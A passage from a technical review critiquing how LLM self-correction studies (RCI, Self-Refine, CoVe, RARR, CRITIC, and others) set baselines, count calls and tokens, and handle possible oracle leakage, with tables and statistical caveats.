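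The low scores without tools are therefore puzzling. A loop that retries only wrong answers cannot finish below its first attempt, yet this one finished up to 19 points below the plain prompt. Its first attempts must have been worse than the plain prompt's, unless the verdicts did not control the retries. The sample transcript suggests why. On a simple question about airline tickets, the model worked out the answer but received "Invalid Action" twice because it had not used the required search-and-finish format. The comparison may therefore measure the effect of that format more than the value of reflection. In the cost test on MATH, the version without tools scored 4.3 points above the plain prompt, but in the main table it scored 10.1 points below.

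First-answer parity fails for other methods too. RCI's initial prompt contains "Let's think step by step", so the chain-of-thought row is a better starting point for it than the plain prompt. The choice reverses some of the results:

| RCI's change relative to | HotpotQA | CommonSenseQA | GPQA | GSM8K | AQUA | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | −1.1 | −3.7 | +1.4 | +0.5 | +5.9 | −0.2 | −5.3 |
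| Chain of thought | −3.6 | −1.7 | +3.5 | −5.0 | +6.9 | +2.3 | +7.4 |

Self-Refine's printed prompts include nine worked Python examples for the first answer and four for the feedback, while the plain prompt has none. Unlike the plain prompt, RARR and RATT can search the web. Each of these methods may improve on its own first answer, but the main table does not report that answer's score.

The call counts are also doubtful. CoVe has four steps, and its sample transcript has five verification questions. Doing all of this in one call would conflict with the prompt's instruction to answer each question independently. A round of RCI takes three calls, not 1.2. RARR is listed at 533 tokens and a plain answer at 791, but RARR starts from a finished answer, so its count probably leaves out the draft. These counts make the paper's ranking unreliable, because it divides accuracy by the product of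 tokens and calls. The paper also has no voting baseline.

The main results show only that several systems with a correction step scored higher than a bare prompt on small samples of questions. With 100 questions and accuracy near 75%, the margin of error for one model is about eight points either way, so many of the differences could be due to chance. The paper's separate measurement of how often CoVe and RARR repaired or broke Claude's answers is better evidence, because it compares the same answers before and after correction.

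### Limits of the classification

Some loops use more than one source of feedback. In one of CRITIC's example prompts, the question is whether two men are both directors, and the proposed answer is "Jerome Robbins". The critique begins with the objection that a yes-or-no question needs a yes or a no, which requires no outside information. The model then searches for each man's profession. Classifying the whole loop as external knowledge would attribute to the search a correction that the model could have made without it. A mixed system needs a label for each source, and measuring how much a source contributed requires a run with that source removed.

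Feedback within the same category can also vary widely in quality. In Huang and colleagues' tests of intrinsic self-correction, Llama 2 70B scored 62.0% on GSM8K before correction and 43.5%, 46.5% or 58.0% after one round, depending on the wording of the critique prompt. The range is wider still among external tools, which include both proof checkers and faulty tests that the model wrote itself.

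Stav and colleagues found similar variation between models in Codenames, a game where the model gives a one-word clue that should point to three target words and away from three decoys. When asked to review its clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 98.7% of them, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Gemini 3 Pro changed 38.4%, and its average score rose from 1.89 to 2.07. The source of feedback determines which claims an experiment can support, but it does not predict the size or direction of the effect.

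Published results are hardest to compare when papers leave out details of their setup. CorrectBench's appendix lists a critique prompt and an improvement prompt under the plain baseline as well as under RCI. If the baseline used them, it was also a correction loop, and every gain measured against it is a gain over another form of self-correction, not over uncorrected answers.

The way a study handles missing answers can also change its result. Stav and colleagues left out questions on which the model returned no response, while in Zhang's checked records, unreadable answers count as wrong. If a model returns nothing on ten questions and answers six of them correctly when called again, counting the missing answers as wrong gives six repairs, while leaving those questions out gives none.

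Zhang's most promising result has a gap of this kind. A small classifier trained on labelled examples uses features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence, to decide whether to request a revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. The classifier did not help Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, where accuracy stayed at 56.1% with selective revision but rose to 83.7% when the model revised every answer.

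The selective method is intrinsic, with a note about the labels used in training, if none of the test questions were also training examples. Zhang acknowledges that it is impossible to confirm this for every run from the surviving records. If the two sets overlapped, the classifier passed information from the answer key into the correction loop, and the 86.0% is partly an oracle result. Until someone reruns the method with separate questions, the sensible entry in a comparison table is "intrinsic if the data were separate, otherwise oracle".
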